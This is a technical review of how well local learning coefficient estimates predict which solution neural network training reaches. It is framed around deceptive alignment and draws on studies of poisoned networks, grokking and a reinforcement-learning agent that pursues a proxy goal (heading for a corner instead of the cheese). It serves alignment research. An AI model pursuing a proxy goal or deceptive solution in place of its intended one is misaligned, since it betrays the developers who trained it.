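Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like (()()), and were labeled true. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were labeled false. A network can label all of these correctly by checking the nesting, or just by comparing the two counts. The rules disagree only on strings like ))((, which have equal counts but aren't properly nested. Li and colleagues kept such strings out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test. A network that follows the nesting rule labels them all false and scores 100%, while one that follows the equal-count rule labels them all true and scores 0%.

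Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds it had trained on, but the test scores varied widely. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Only three of those 28 rejected every test string, so most of the "nesting" solutions are approximate.

Which rule a network learned depended heavily on its depth. Of the 66 networks that scored 0%, 61 had one layer, five had three and none had two. Weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights toward zero, made the equal-count rule more common in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule more common in networks with two. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on such settings. Chance also mattered, since changing only the starting weights or the order of the data sometimes moved the test score by more than 90 percentage points.

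Eighteen one-layer networks trained without weight decay used neither known solution and judged the test strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have relied on this rule for the training strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. A comparison between two known solutions can miss a third one like this.

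### Predicting which examples matter

Wang and Murfet used these networks to test whether they could change which rule training produces by changing the LLCs of the two solutions. To choose the new training data, they used susceptibilities. A susceptibility is the rate at which an average over the local posterior changes as one training example gets slightly more weight. Here the average is of the loss, measured relative to the loss at the checkpoint, which is the quantity that the LLC estimator multiplies by nβ. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility for an example x is

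−covariance of (loss on all the data) and (loss on x − loss on all the data)

where the covariance is over draws from the local posterior. Suppose that the draws with a high overall loss tend to do relatively well on x. Giving x more weight makes those draws more likely, so the average overall loss goes up and the susceptibility is positive. Wang and Murfet interpret a positive value as a sign that more examples like x would raise the solution's LLC.

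They computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of the networks. They then compared the three networks with the highest test scores, all about 91%, with the three lowest, which scored 11% or less. Two types of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings would be properly nested without their last two closing parentheses. They had higher susceptibilities in the nesting networks, so adding more of them should raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
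- "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by two, and at most of their positions the closing parentheses so far tend to outnumber the opening ones. They had higher susceptibilities in the equal-count networks, so adding more of them should raise the LLC of the equal-count solution.

Wang and Murfet made one new dataset for each type by replacing some of the false strings. Almost-nested strings make up about 0.5% of randomly generated strings, but more than a third of the false strings in the first new dataset. For almost-equal strings and the second dataset, the corresponding figures are about 4% and about 70%. Both rules still label every string in both datasets correctly.

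### What happened after retraining

Wang and Murfet first estimated the LLCs of 15 existing three-layer networks on each dataset, without retraining them. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

| Training data | LLC of nesting networks | LLC of equal-count networks | Mean test score of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 31.0% |
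| More almost-nested strings | Much higher | Almost unchanged | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | Much lower | Lower, by less | 49.7% |

The almost-nested strings worked as predicted. They raised the LLC of the nesting solution, and all 100 new networks learned the equal-count rule.

The susceptibilities wrongly predicted that the almost-equal strings would raise the LLC of the equal-count solution. The LLC fell in every network, and it fell most in the nesting networks. The LLC gap between the two solutions still moved in favor of nesting, and more of the new networks learned the nesting rule. In both cases, the measured change in the gap matched the change in what training produced, even though the susceptibilities predicted the LLCs correctly in only one. Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction may have failed because it used a formula for very small changes to estimate the effect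 of large ones.

Another possible reason is that the susceptibility, by definition, tracks the average of the original loss, while an LLC estimate on the new data uses the new loss, and the two can move in opposite directions. For a single parameter whose loss has curvature 5, the formula for quadratic losses gives an estimate of 0.25 at Wang and Murfet's settings of nβ = 100 and γ = 500. If new data raise the curvature to 6, the estimate rises to 0.27. But the draws now stay closer to the checkpoint, so the average of the original loss, multiplied by nβ, falls to 0.23. Using the susceptibility to predict the change in the estimate would therefore give the wrong sign.

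The exact LLC in this example is 1/2 at either curvature, and the exact LLCs in the experiment may not have changed either. The new datasets contain only kinds of string that could occur in the original data, in different proportions. If a network fits every string exactly, changing the proportions multiplies the loss near that solution by a factor between two positive constants, which does not change the exponent in the volume law. The shifts Wang and Murfet measured would then reflect how steeply the loss rises. Steepness also affects the posterior odds, through the constant in the volume law, so the estimates could still predict what training will do. But the result would support the estimates at particular settings rather than the theorem about the LLC.

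There may also be a simpler explanation that doesn't involve the LLC. An almost-nested string breaks the nesting rule only at its last two positions, which gives little signal to a network that looks for such violations. An almost-equal string usually breaks the nesting rule at many positions, while its counts are off by only two. Networks might therefore learn whichever rule gives the clearer signal on the new strings. Wang and Murfet could have tested this by also choosing strings with a simpler measure, such as the loss in each group of networks, but they report no such comparison. Even so, they used susceptibilities to find these types of string using only data on which the two rules agree, as a method for influencing deceptive alignment would have to do.

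### Changes in the LLC and its starting level

The retraining experiment tests whether changing the LLC gap goes with a change in what training produces, whereas simplicity claims are usually about the gap itself. On the original data, most of the new networks learned the equal-count rule. Wang and Murfet plot the LLCs on that data but don't discuss whether this rule had the lower LLC.

If the equal-count rule had the lower LLC, the LLC would have predicted the more common outcome without any change to the data. If the nesting rule had the lower LLC, something else must have outweighed it, such as the constants in the volume law or the path that training took, and a safety case could not rely on comparing LLCs alone. Either way, 15 networks of one architecture would be weak evidence for a general rule, since Li and colleagues found that the preferred rule changes with depth.

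Wang and Murfet also treat both solutions as having zero loss, but 99% accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two losses are equal, which the comparison requires.

Li and colleagues had another way to tell, using ordinary training strings, which rule a network used. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where a string breaks the nesting rule from positions where it doesn't. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the test strings, but only 68% of those that scored above 50% had such a head. Unlike the LLC, this method predicts behavior on unseen strings directly, but the researchers had to know what to look for. The heads also don't always cause the behavior. When the researchers made all heads attend evenly to every earlier position, networks with the more common type of these heads tended to follow the nesting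 rule more closely.

### Memorizing and generalizing

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly improves on them. Researchers often study it with modular addition, where the network has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime number p. If p is 53, there are 2,809 possible pairs (a, b), and the network trains on some of them. It can memorize the answers for those pairs or learn a method that works for all pairs.

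Both solutions fit the training pairs, so researchers can compare their LLCs by treating those pairs as the whole data distribution. This comparison resembles deceptive alignment less than the parentheses study does, because researchers can tell which solution a network has reached by testing it on ordinary held-out data.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to one that generalizes and has a lower LLC. The evidence includes 100 training runs with p = 53, using networks with 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply and accuracy on training pairs hardly changed.

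The average curvature of the loss followed almost the same course as the LLC until the end of the transition, so up to that point the LLC added little information beyond this simpler measure. Afterward, the LLC continued to fall while the curvature rose.

The same paper derives formulas for the LLCs of both kinds of solution, where K is the number of hidden units. For the networks in the experiment, they give:

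| Solution | Formula for the LLC | Value at p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| General | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

This is the opposite of the order the paper argues for. But the two formulas aren't comparable, because the one for memorizing holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights, while the one for the general solution counts both layers. The formula for the general solution also assumes that all 1,024 units do different things. If many were redundant, the value would be lower, and with 343 or fewer distinct units it would fall below 27,136. The formulas therefore don't establish that the general solution has the lower LLC, and the support for that claim comes from the training curves. Some checkpoints on those curves may not be at a minimum, and LLC estimates for such checkpoints can be badly wrong.

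The formula for the general solution predicts that its LLC grows linearly with p and with the number of hidden units, and the values measured at the end of training grew linearly with both. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had already found linear growth with p in a 2023 hackathon project.

### Whether the LLC predicts when networks generalize

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy between the two solutions predicts how long the delay lasts. The idea comes from a law in chemistry that the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs for p = 53, and only 168 grokked within the run. Among these, the delay was weakly related to the change in free energy.

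Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret. The chemical law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada measured the difference between the states. Two valleys can differ greatly in depth and still have only a low ridge between them. The paper's sign conventions are also inconsistent, so it's unclear which direction would confirm the hypothesis. In a second test, on 60 very small networks of a different kind, the direction of the relationship changed with the method used to detect transitions. Lakkapragada considers that test inconclusive and lists measuring the barrier as future work.

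A footnote in the same paper reports that, on the task of fitting a wave-shaped curve, a wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower LLC than a linear model built from sine and cosine functions. The two models have different architectures, so they aren't competing solutions in the sense used here. But the result shows that when architectures differ, the solution with the lower LLC can be the one that generalizes worse.

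Lakkapragada also estimated LLCs for polynomials, where the exact value is half the number of coefficients as long as there are enough data points. The estimates were too low. Lakkapragada attributes this to restricting the inputs to an interval, saying that this lets different coefficients give the same function. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, so a more likely cause is that the loss rises very slowly in some directions, which the estimator treats as flat. The shortfall was larger on narrower intervals, as expected if this is the cause.

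Optimizer settings can also affect whether a network memorizes or generalizes. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports experiments on modular addition with p = 127, using 20% of the pairs as training data and Adam, a variant of SGD, as the optimizer. Training found general solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but solutions that did not generalize at 0.005. The learning rate isn't part of the loss, so it can't change the LLC of either solution, and a prediction based only on LLCs would be the same at all three rates.

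### Measuring the volume itself

The LLC measures how fast the volume of good parameters shrinks, but one can also try to estimate that volume directly. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate what they call the local volume, which is the probability that a random draw from the distribution of starting weights would land near a trained network and behave almost exactly like it. This is close to the calculation in parameter space that both sides of the dispute over counting arguments wanted.

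To decide which networks behave alike, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. Their usual limit is an average of 0.01 nats. Starting from the trained network, they pick a random direction and find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. In a network with N parameters, if every region of parameter space counts equally, the volume is

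volume = constant × average of r^N over all directions

With millions of parameters, a few rare directions dominate this average. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, a direction in which r is 0.001% longer than in another contributes about 600 trillion times as much. A random sample almost always misses these rare directions, so the estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by using the optimizer's record of past gradients to sample flatter directions more often. This made their estimates much larger, but they don't know how close the results are to the true volumes.

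Their main comparison, like the experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, used "poisoned" networks, which fit their training data but learn to fail on other data. A poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million parameters ended training with a smaller local volume than a normal one. The difference also appeared on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. This supports the volume hypothesis, the idea that networks generalize well because solutions that generalize take up more of parameter space.

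For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poisoned network had learned less at first because of the extra term in the loss. Comparing volumes is therefore weak evidence about which solution is simpler until both networks fit the data equally well.

### Why volume and exponent can disagree

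A solution can have a higher LLC than another and still have a larger volume. Suppose the loss is w1² + w2² around solution A and 1,000,000 × w1² around solution B, where w2 can vary freely between −1 and 1. A has an LLC of 1 and B has an LLC of 1/2.

| Tolerated loss | Area around A | Area around B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.0004 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000000031 | 0.0000004 |

At the larger tolerance, A's region is almost 80 times as large as B's, because B's loss is so steep in one direction. At the smaller tolerance, B's region is more than 12 times as large as A's. Bayesian learning from n examples depends on the volume at a tolerance of about 1/n, so it would favor A with a few thousand examples and B with many millions. The volume at that tolerance is therefore a more direct measure than the LLC, which gives the order that holds once there are enough data.

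A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to only about 100 examples. Scherlis and Belrose also tried other tolerances, and over a wide range the estimated volume shrank with an exponent close to N/2, the value for a regular model. If that exponent were correct, it would be the same for the normal and poisoned networks, and their volumes would differ only in the constant.

The method itself may produce this exponent. In almost any direction from solution B, the distance to the limit is proportional to the square root of the tolerance. Squaring that distance gives an area proportional to the tolerance, and so an exponent of 1 instead of the correct 1/2. One could detect the error only by measuring along directions very close to the flat one. Scherlis and Belrose suggest other reasons for the exponent, including their use of KL divergence instead of training loss.

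*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes two further weaknesses of such volume estimates. The estimates include only the part of the region that straight lines from the trained network can reach, and, like the older flatness measures, they can change when one rescales adjacent layers. The second weakness is less serious for estimating the probability of drawing a solution from the starting distribution, because rescaling the weights also changes their probability under that distribution.

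Other work on the volume hypothesis has given mixed results. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which general solutions filled much more of parameter space than memorizing ones. On this view, grokking takes so long because the parameters move slowly once the loss is low. But Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that networks found by random sampling in some experiments fit the training data but generalized poorly. They suspected that dataset size explained the conflict, and tested this on networks whose weights can take only two values. Gradient-based training generalized better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the dataset grew. With little data, then, volume alone may not reliably predict which solution training will reach.

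## What the estimates show over whole training runs

The posterior odds in the free energy formula describe a Bayesian learner, which gives some weight to every parameter setting at once and shifts that weight as examples arrive, even between solutions separated by high loss. Gradient training follows a single path from a random starting point and can reach only the solutions that path leads to. The LLC can therefore support a claim about what training produces only if Bayesian learning and gradient training favor similar solutions.

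In 2021, Mingard and colleagues found early evidence that SGD and Bayesian learning favor similar functions. As Hubinger noted, they found that SGD reaches a given function about as often as random sampling that keeps only the samples that fit the data, which is a simple form of Bayesian learning. But Pakman and colleagues later found that gradient training generalized better than random sampling when there was little data. Both studies compare only where training ends, so neither shows whether training passes through solutions in the order the theory predicts.

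In the AXRP interview, Murfet says that no rigorous argument justifies the step from "more examples" in the theory to "more training" in practice, and he treats the theory as a source of predictions to test. The predictions should be most reliable when training could take either of two similar next steps, one that lowers the loss more and one that adds less complexity. If two solutions are far apart in parameter space, which one training reaches depends on its whole trajectory, and the posterior may be of little use for predicting the outcome. Hubinger's argument that a few steps could turn a rough proxy into a long-term goal is about a choice between nearby solutions, unlike his argument that training finds the simplest solution by any route.

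Murfet also points out that an LLC estimate is informative even without this link, because it describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights. That may be enough for following a network's development, but a simplicity claim needs the link because it is a claim about which solution training will favor.

### A toy network with known solutions

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two processes in a network small enough to analyze exactly. Each input has six numbers, called features, only one of which is nonzero. The network compresses the input to two numbers and then estimates all six from them. It represents each feature as an arrow in a plane. Chen and colleagues proved that some arrangements with the arrows pointing to the corners of a regular polygon are critical points, where the slope of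 the loss is zero.

| Solution | Output for the sixth feature | Exact LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Always zero | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | Always its average value, 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | A reconstruction, as for the other five | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The network has 18 parameters. Rotating all the arrows together does not change the output, so the hexagon has 17 directions in which the loss rises, and its LLC is 17/2. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can also vary without affecting the output, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

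The theory predicts that the posterior will favor the pentagon when there are few examples and the hexagon when there are more. The free energy formula puts the switch at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700, so the predicted jumps do occur, at least in this system. Murfet says the constant terms also matter at these sample sizes, so the match doesn't show that the loss and the LLC are enough on their own.

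They then trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting close to four-cornered solutions with high loss so that any transitions would be easy to see. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The estimated LLC rose at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". In another 400 runs, which started from samples of the posterior at 100 examples, the loss also levelled off at the values of the known solutions. The LLC estimates were negative for some of the most degenerate solutions, but the order of the estimates was still correct.

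Some of the posterior's jumps did not occur in training. Chen and colleagues never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some runs went from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess, which has the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss. The two main terms of the free energy formula therefore favor the hexagon at any number of examples. Runs probably did not reach the hexagon because it is hard to get to from the plain pentagon.

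Chen and colleagues therefore propose only a one-way link, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each transition in training corresponds to a transition in the posterior, but a transition in the posterior need not correspond to one in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is true, training may never reach a solution that the posterior favors.

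### Stages in small transformers

Researchers don't know the possible solutions of a language model in advance, so they have looked for signs of transitions in the LLC curve. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000, was trained to predict the next output in a series of input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule. The researchers smoothed each LLC curve, marked the points where it leveled off, and treated the periods between those points as stages. They checked what had changed in the network only after they had identified the stages.

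| Model | Training steps | What the network learned or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 to 900 | Which word fragments tend to follow which |
| Language | 900 to 6,500 | Common longer sequences, using word position |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous fragment |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | Attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text |
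| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | The best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | How to use the examples to predict the output |
| Regression | 40,000 to 320,000 (two stages) | Better predictions on typical inputs, worse on unusually large ones |

The heads that form in the fourth language stage let the model complete an unfamiliar name, such as "Dursley", if the name appeared earlier in the text. All the stages in the table appeared in each of five runs with different random seeds.

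The match between stages and changes in the network is good evidence that the LLC curve reflects real changes during training. But the curve doesn't identify what the network has learned, so Hoogland and colleagues needed separate measures for each task, such as how closely the model's predictions matched the frequencies of pairs of fragments. Each model also had a final stage in which they found no significant change. Someone monitoring a training run for deception could likewise use a change in the LLC to decide when to examine the network, but they would still need another way to work out what to look for.

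Hoogland and colleagues also leave open whether changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure. In a later version of the paper, they replaced "drives" in the title with "and".

#### Stages in which the LLC falls

The "opposing staircases" pattern doesn't hold in every stage. In the language model, the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. In the regression model, it fell sharply after step 40,000. Many weights in the regression model's final normalization layer went to zero during this period, so its predictions came to depend on only a few internal dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because many other parameters then had little effect on the output.

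The theory does not fully explain such a fall. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the two main terms of the free energy formula favor it from the start. We would then not expect a Bayesian learner to go through the more complex solution first, yet the regression model took tens of thousands of steps to leave it. This again suggests that the path training takes affects which solution a model has at a given step.

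As its LLC fell, the regression model also did worse on inputs much larger than those in its training data, even while it improved on typical ones. A lower LLC can therefore accompany worse performance outside the training distribution.

#### Can the curves be trusted?

The LLC is defined at minima of the loss, but most of these checkpoints are not minima. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates only with a strong enough pull toward the checkpoint, and they call the reason for this an open problem. One possible explanation, from Chen and Murfet, is that the estimates describe a simplified data distribution without the weaker patterns. A checkpoint could then be close to a minimum for that distribution even though the loss on the real data is still falling.

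Murfet trusts changes in a language model's estimated LLC more than its absolute values, which are probably wrong. But as earlier examples showed, a change in slope or curvature can also change the estimate, even if the exact LLC stays the same. Hoogland and colleagues partly addressed this by tracking the total curvature and the largest curvature of the regression model. These measures missed three of the four stage boundaries, so the LLC curve was not simply following them. But both measures depend mostly on the directions with the highest curvature, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the many directions with lower curvature.

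An estimate for the whole network may also hide changes in its parts. Murfet gives the example of a large model that steadily memorizes the names of US presidents while an unrelated structure forms elsewhere. Its loss would keep falling and might show no plateau. Estimating refined LLCs for single components avoids some of this problem, and Wang and colleagues used them to detect attention heads taking on different roles during training. But each refined LLC depends on the rest of the network at that checkpoint, so it describes how one solution develops and doesn't rank whole solutions.

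### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

A more demanding test is whether the theory can predict how a training run will change when the data change. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a regression task like the one above. Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs generated by a hidden rule. The researchers trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters, drawing the rules either from a fixed list of between one and 32,768 rules or from an unlimited supply of new ones.

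A network can do this task in two ways. The general solution, known as ridge regression, estimates the rule from the examples and works equally well for rules that aren't on the list. The specialized solution memorizes the list and averages its rules, giving most weight to those that best fit the examples. For any finite list, the specialized solution has lower loss, but its advantage shrinks as the list grows.

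Carroll and colleagues expected the specialized solution to become more complex as the list grew, because the network has more to memorize. The free energy formula then suggests three patterns of training, and they observed all of them:

| Rules on the list | What happened in training | Explanation from the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | The network went straight to the specialized solution | That solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC |
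| 16 to 128 | It approached the general solution, then specialized | The general solution's lower LLC matters more at first, and its higher loss matters more later |
| 362 or more | It went to the general solution and stayed there | The difference in loss is too small to matter by the end of training |

They then estimated the LLCs of the fully trained networks. For short lists, where the networks had specialized, the LLC rose with list length. The specialized networks' LLC passed that of the general solution at about the list length where networks began to approach the general solution first. This is the strongest support for the theory in any of these studies, because the LLC helps explain a difference between training runs and not just a change within one.

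However, the comparison is weakened because Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the two solutions on different data. They used networks trained on short lists for the specialized solution and networks trained on long or unlimited lists for the general one. The LLC depends on the data, so the general solution might have a different LLC on a list of 64 rules. A run on that list only passes near the general solution, and the checkpoint where it comes closest may not be a minimum. Researchers who follow a single training path often have this problem, because they have no trained example of the solution that the network left or never reached.

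The specialized solution's estimated LLC also unexpectedly stopped rising once the list had more than 32 rules, possibly because the networks had learned that solution only approximately. The theory predicts that a network will eventually specialize for any finite list, since with enough data even a tiny difference in loss outweighs the difference in LLC, but networks trained on 362 or more rules showed no sign of specializing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training may have been too short, that the networks may have lacked the capacity to memorize so many rules or lost the ability to change, or that gradient training may differ from Bayesian learning. Anyone making a safety case that relied on the network keeping the general solution would need to know which of these explanations was true.

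The two solutions have different losses, so the experiment tests the tradeoff between loss and LLC. The argument about deceptive alignment concerns solutions with equal losses, where only the LLC and the smaller terms of the formula matter. More data can't reverse the LLC's ranking of such solutions, so the tradeoff can't explain a late move from one to the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem for grokking and say that the smaller terms might explain the late move there.

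### How optimizer settings affect the LLC

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In separate sets of runs, they varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum, which is how much of each step carries over into the next. They then compared the solutions at the end of training, most of which had training losses close to zero. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy.

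This result fits the idea that simpler solutions generalize better. But it also shows that the LLC can't be the only influence on which solution training finds. All the runs had the same network and data, so a prediction based only on LLCs would be the same for every run, just as it would be for every learning rate in the modular addition experiments.

Curvature may explain part of the pattern. Plain gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the curvature is greater than 2 divided by the learning rate, because each step overshoots by more than the last. A higher learning rate therefore pushes training toward flatter minima, which can lower the estimates without changing the exact LLC. The ResNet18 runs don't separate this effect from a real difference in the exact LLC.

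A simplicity claim therefore has to specify the optimizer settings as well as the network and the data. A developer who showed that one solution was favored at a low learning rate would have to check again before changing the rate.

### Reinforcement learning

Many safety claims are about models trained by reinforcement learning, where a model acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. The original theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that examples come from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, they come from the model's own actions, which change as it learns.

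*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. To evaluate a candidate policy, or rule for choosing actions, one can then use episodes that other policies produced. Each episode gets a weight equal to its probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the candidate was twice as likely to produce an episode, the episode counts double. The main theorem says that a Bayesian learner with this data obeys the same kind of formula as before:

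free energy ≈ n × regret + LLC × log n

Here n is the number of episodes. The theorem requires that no episode's total reward exceed the average that the best policy would get from the same starting point. This holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail if results depend on chance, because a lucky episode may exceed that average. Many realistic settings could therefore violate the condition, such as conversations with people who respond unpredictably.

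The experiment used a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In the main set of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training typically went through three phases, with a sharp drop in regret and a sharp rise in the estimated LLC between them:

| Phase | What the mouse did | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
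|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Went directly to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The researchers picked these settings because they produced both transitions in the highest proportion of runs. With some other settings, networks skipped the second phase. During the third phase, the LLC estimate gradually fell in every run, although the mouse's behavior hardly changed. As in the regression model, the LLC reflected something about how the network represented its solution that didn't show in its behavior.

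The second phase shows how an agent can do fairly well while pursuing the wrong goal. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. According to the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner favors this simpler policy if

LLC gap > (n / log n) × regret gap

If the average estimates are accurate, the LLC gap between the second and third phases is about 203. After a million episodes, a Bayesian learner would then favor the corner-seeking policy only if that policy's regret was higher by less than 0.0028, where the most the mouse can earn in an episode is 1. This result depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the regret gap ten times as large but leaves the best policy and all the LLCs unchanged. A language model's loss doesn't have this problem, because the probabilities the model assigns fix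 the scale of the loss.

The paper leaves open how this Bayesian learner relates to actual reinforcement learning. Its experiment supports the predicted sequence of phases, in which regret falls as the LLC rises, but doesn't test whether the LLC predicts the choice between two policies with equal regret, the case that matters for deceptive alignment.

The same grid could be used for such a test. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, going to the corner and going to the cheese both have zero regret, and networks learn to go to the corner. The reported averages are for the mixed episodes, where the two policies have different regrets. Estimating the LLC of each policy on the corner-only episodes would show whether the policy that training produces also has the lower LLC.

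## Whether the estimates hold up in billion-parameter language models

Nobody knows the exact LLC of a large language model, so researchers can check an estimate only indirectly. They can compare it with something that should rise and fall with the LLC, such as how hard the model is to compress, or examine whether the sampler behaves as the theory requires. Two studies of the Pythia language models each took one of these approaches, and their results differ on whether the estimates are reliable.

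### Rounding the weights

The description-length theorem does not cover the compression methods that developers use, but alongside it Urdshals and colleagues argued informally that the number of bits each weight needs should grow linearly with the LLC. They tested this by quantization, rounding every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each number of values, they searched for the range that kept the loss lowest. They then found the smallest number of values at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5 nats. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend near it. Other tolerances gave similar results.

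The test covered models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. It excluded later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed to have become unstable. Over much of training, the number of bits rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect line, although they exclude some checkpoints.

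Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less clear results:

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the best range | Nearly linear over much of training |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | As predicted, but less linear |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly as predicted, but flat late in training for the largest model |
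| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as predicted |
| Adding equal noise to every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads and retraining | Too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the equal-noise results reflect changes in the size of the weights during training.

The linear fit between compressibility and the estimated LLC is weaker evidence than its R² suggests, because the estimated LLC rose steadily with training in all but the smallest models. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted compressibility against the training step instead, the curves looked much the same. Any quantity that rises steadily during training would therefore have done fairly well on this test.

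The effect is also far larger than the argument predicts. At a tolerance of 0.5, the predicted number of bits per weight is the LLC divided by the number of parameters. In a model with a billion parameters, a rise of 300 in the LLC should therefore add 0.0000003 bits per weight. Going from 16 values to 18 adds 0.17 bits, over 500,000 times as much. The constant in the volume law, which the argument ignores, could explain the difference. In that case, the line would mostly reflect the constant rather than the LLC, and the constant depends on how steeply the loss rises.

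Urdshals and colleagues estimate LLCs in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they list these low values among the serious problems with current practice. By comparison, the two-layer linear network described earlier has an exact LLC of 3,750 with only 20,000 parameters. The estimates also depend on the inverse temperature, so they compare only checkpoints of the same model at the same settings, on the hypothesis that this dependence doesn't distort such comparisons.

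### How far the samples move

Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun examined the sampler itself in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026). They studied all 154 public checkpoints of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. They divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each position in the text separately.

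An LLC estimate is supposed to describe the neighborhood of one solution, so the sampled networks should behave like the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the predictions stay nearly the same. Among other conditions, the average KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions must be at most 0.02 nats, and accuracy must change by at most two percentage points. They ran SGLD for 160 steps on each of five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints, with two chains for each of these 24 cases, giving 48 chains per setting.

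| Localization strength | Step size | Typical movement, as a multiple of weight size | Chains that ended inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0 of 48 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0 of 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 |

The first two rows use the standard localization strength of a widely used software library. In these rows, nearly all the movement in the weights came from the random noise that SGLD adds at each step, because the contribution from the loss gradient was less than a hundredth as large. The gradient still gradually trained the network on the sampling data, so the average loss fell below the checkpoint's, and 21 to 24 of the 24 estimates were negative, depending on the settings.

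The negative values are partly due to the data. Ji and colleagues measured the loss on strings of brackets, but Pythia was trained on general text, so the checkpoints were not at a minimum of that loss. Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia's own training data and had less of this problem.

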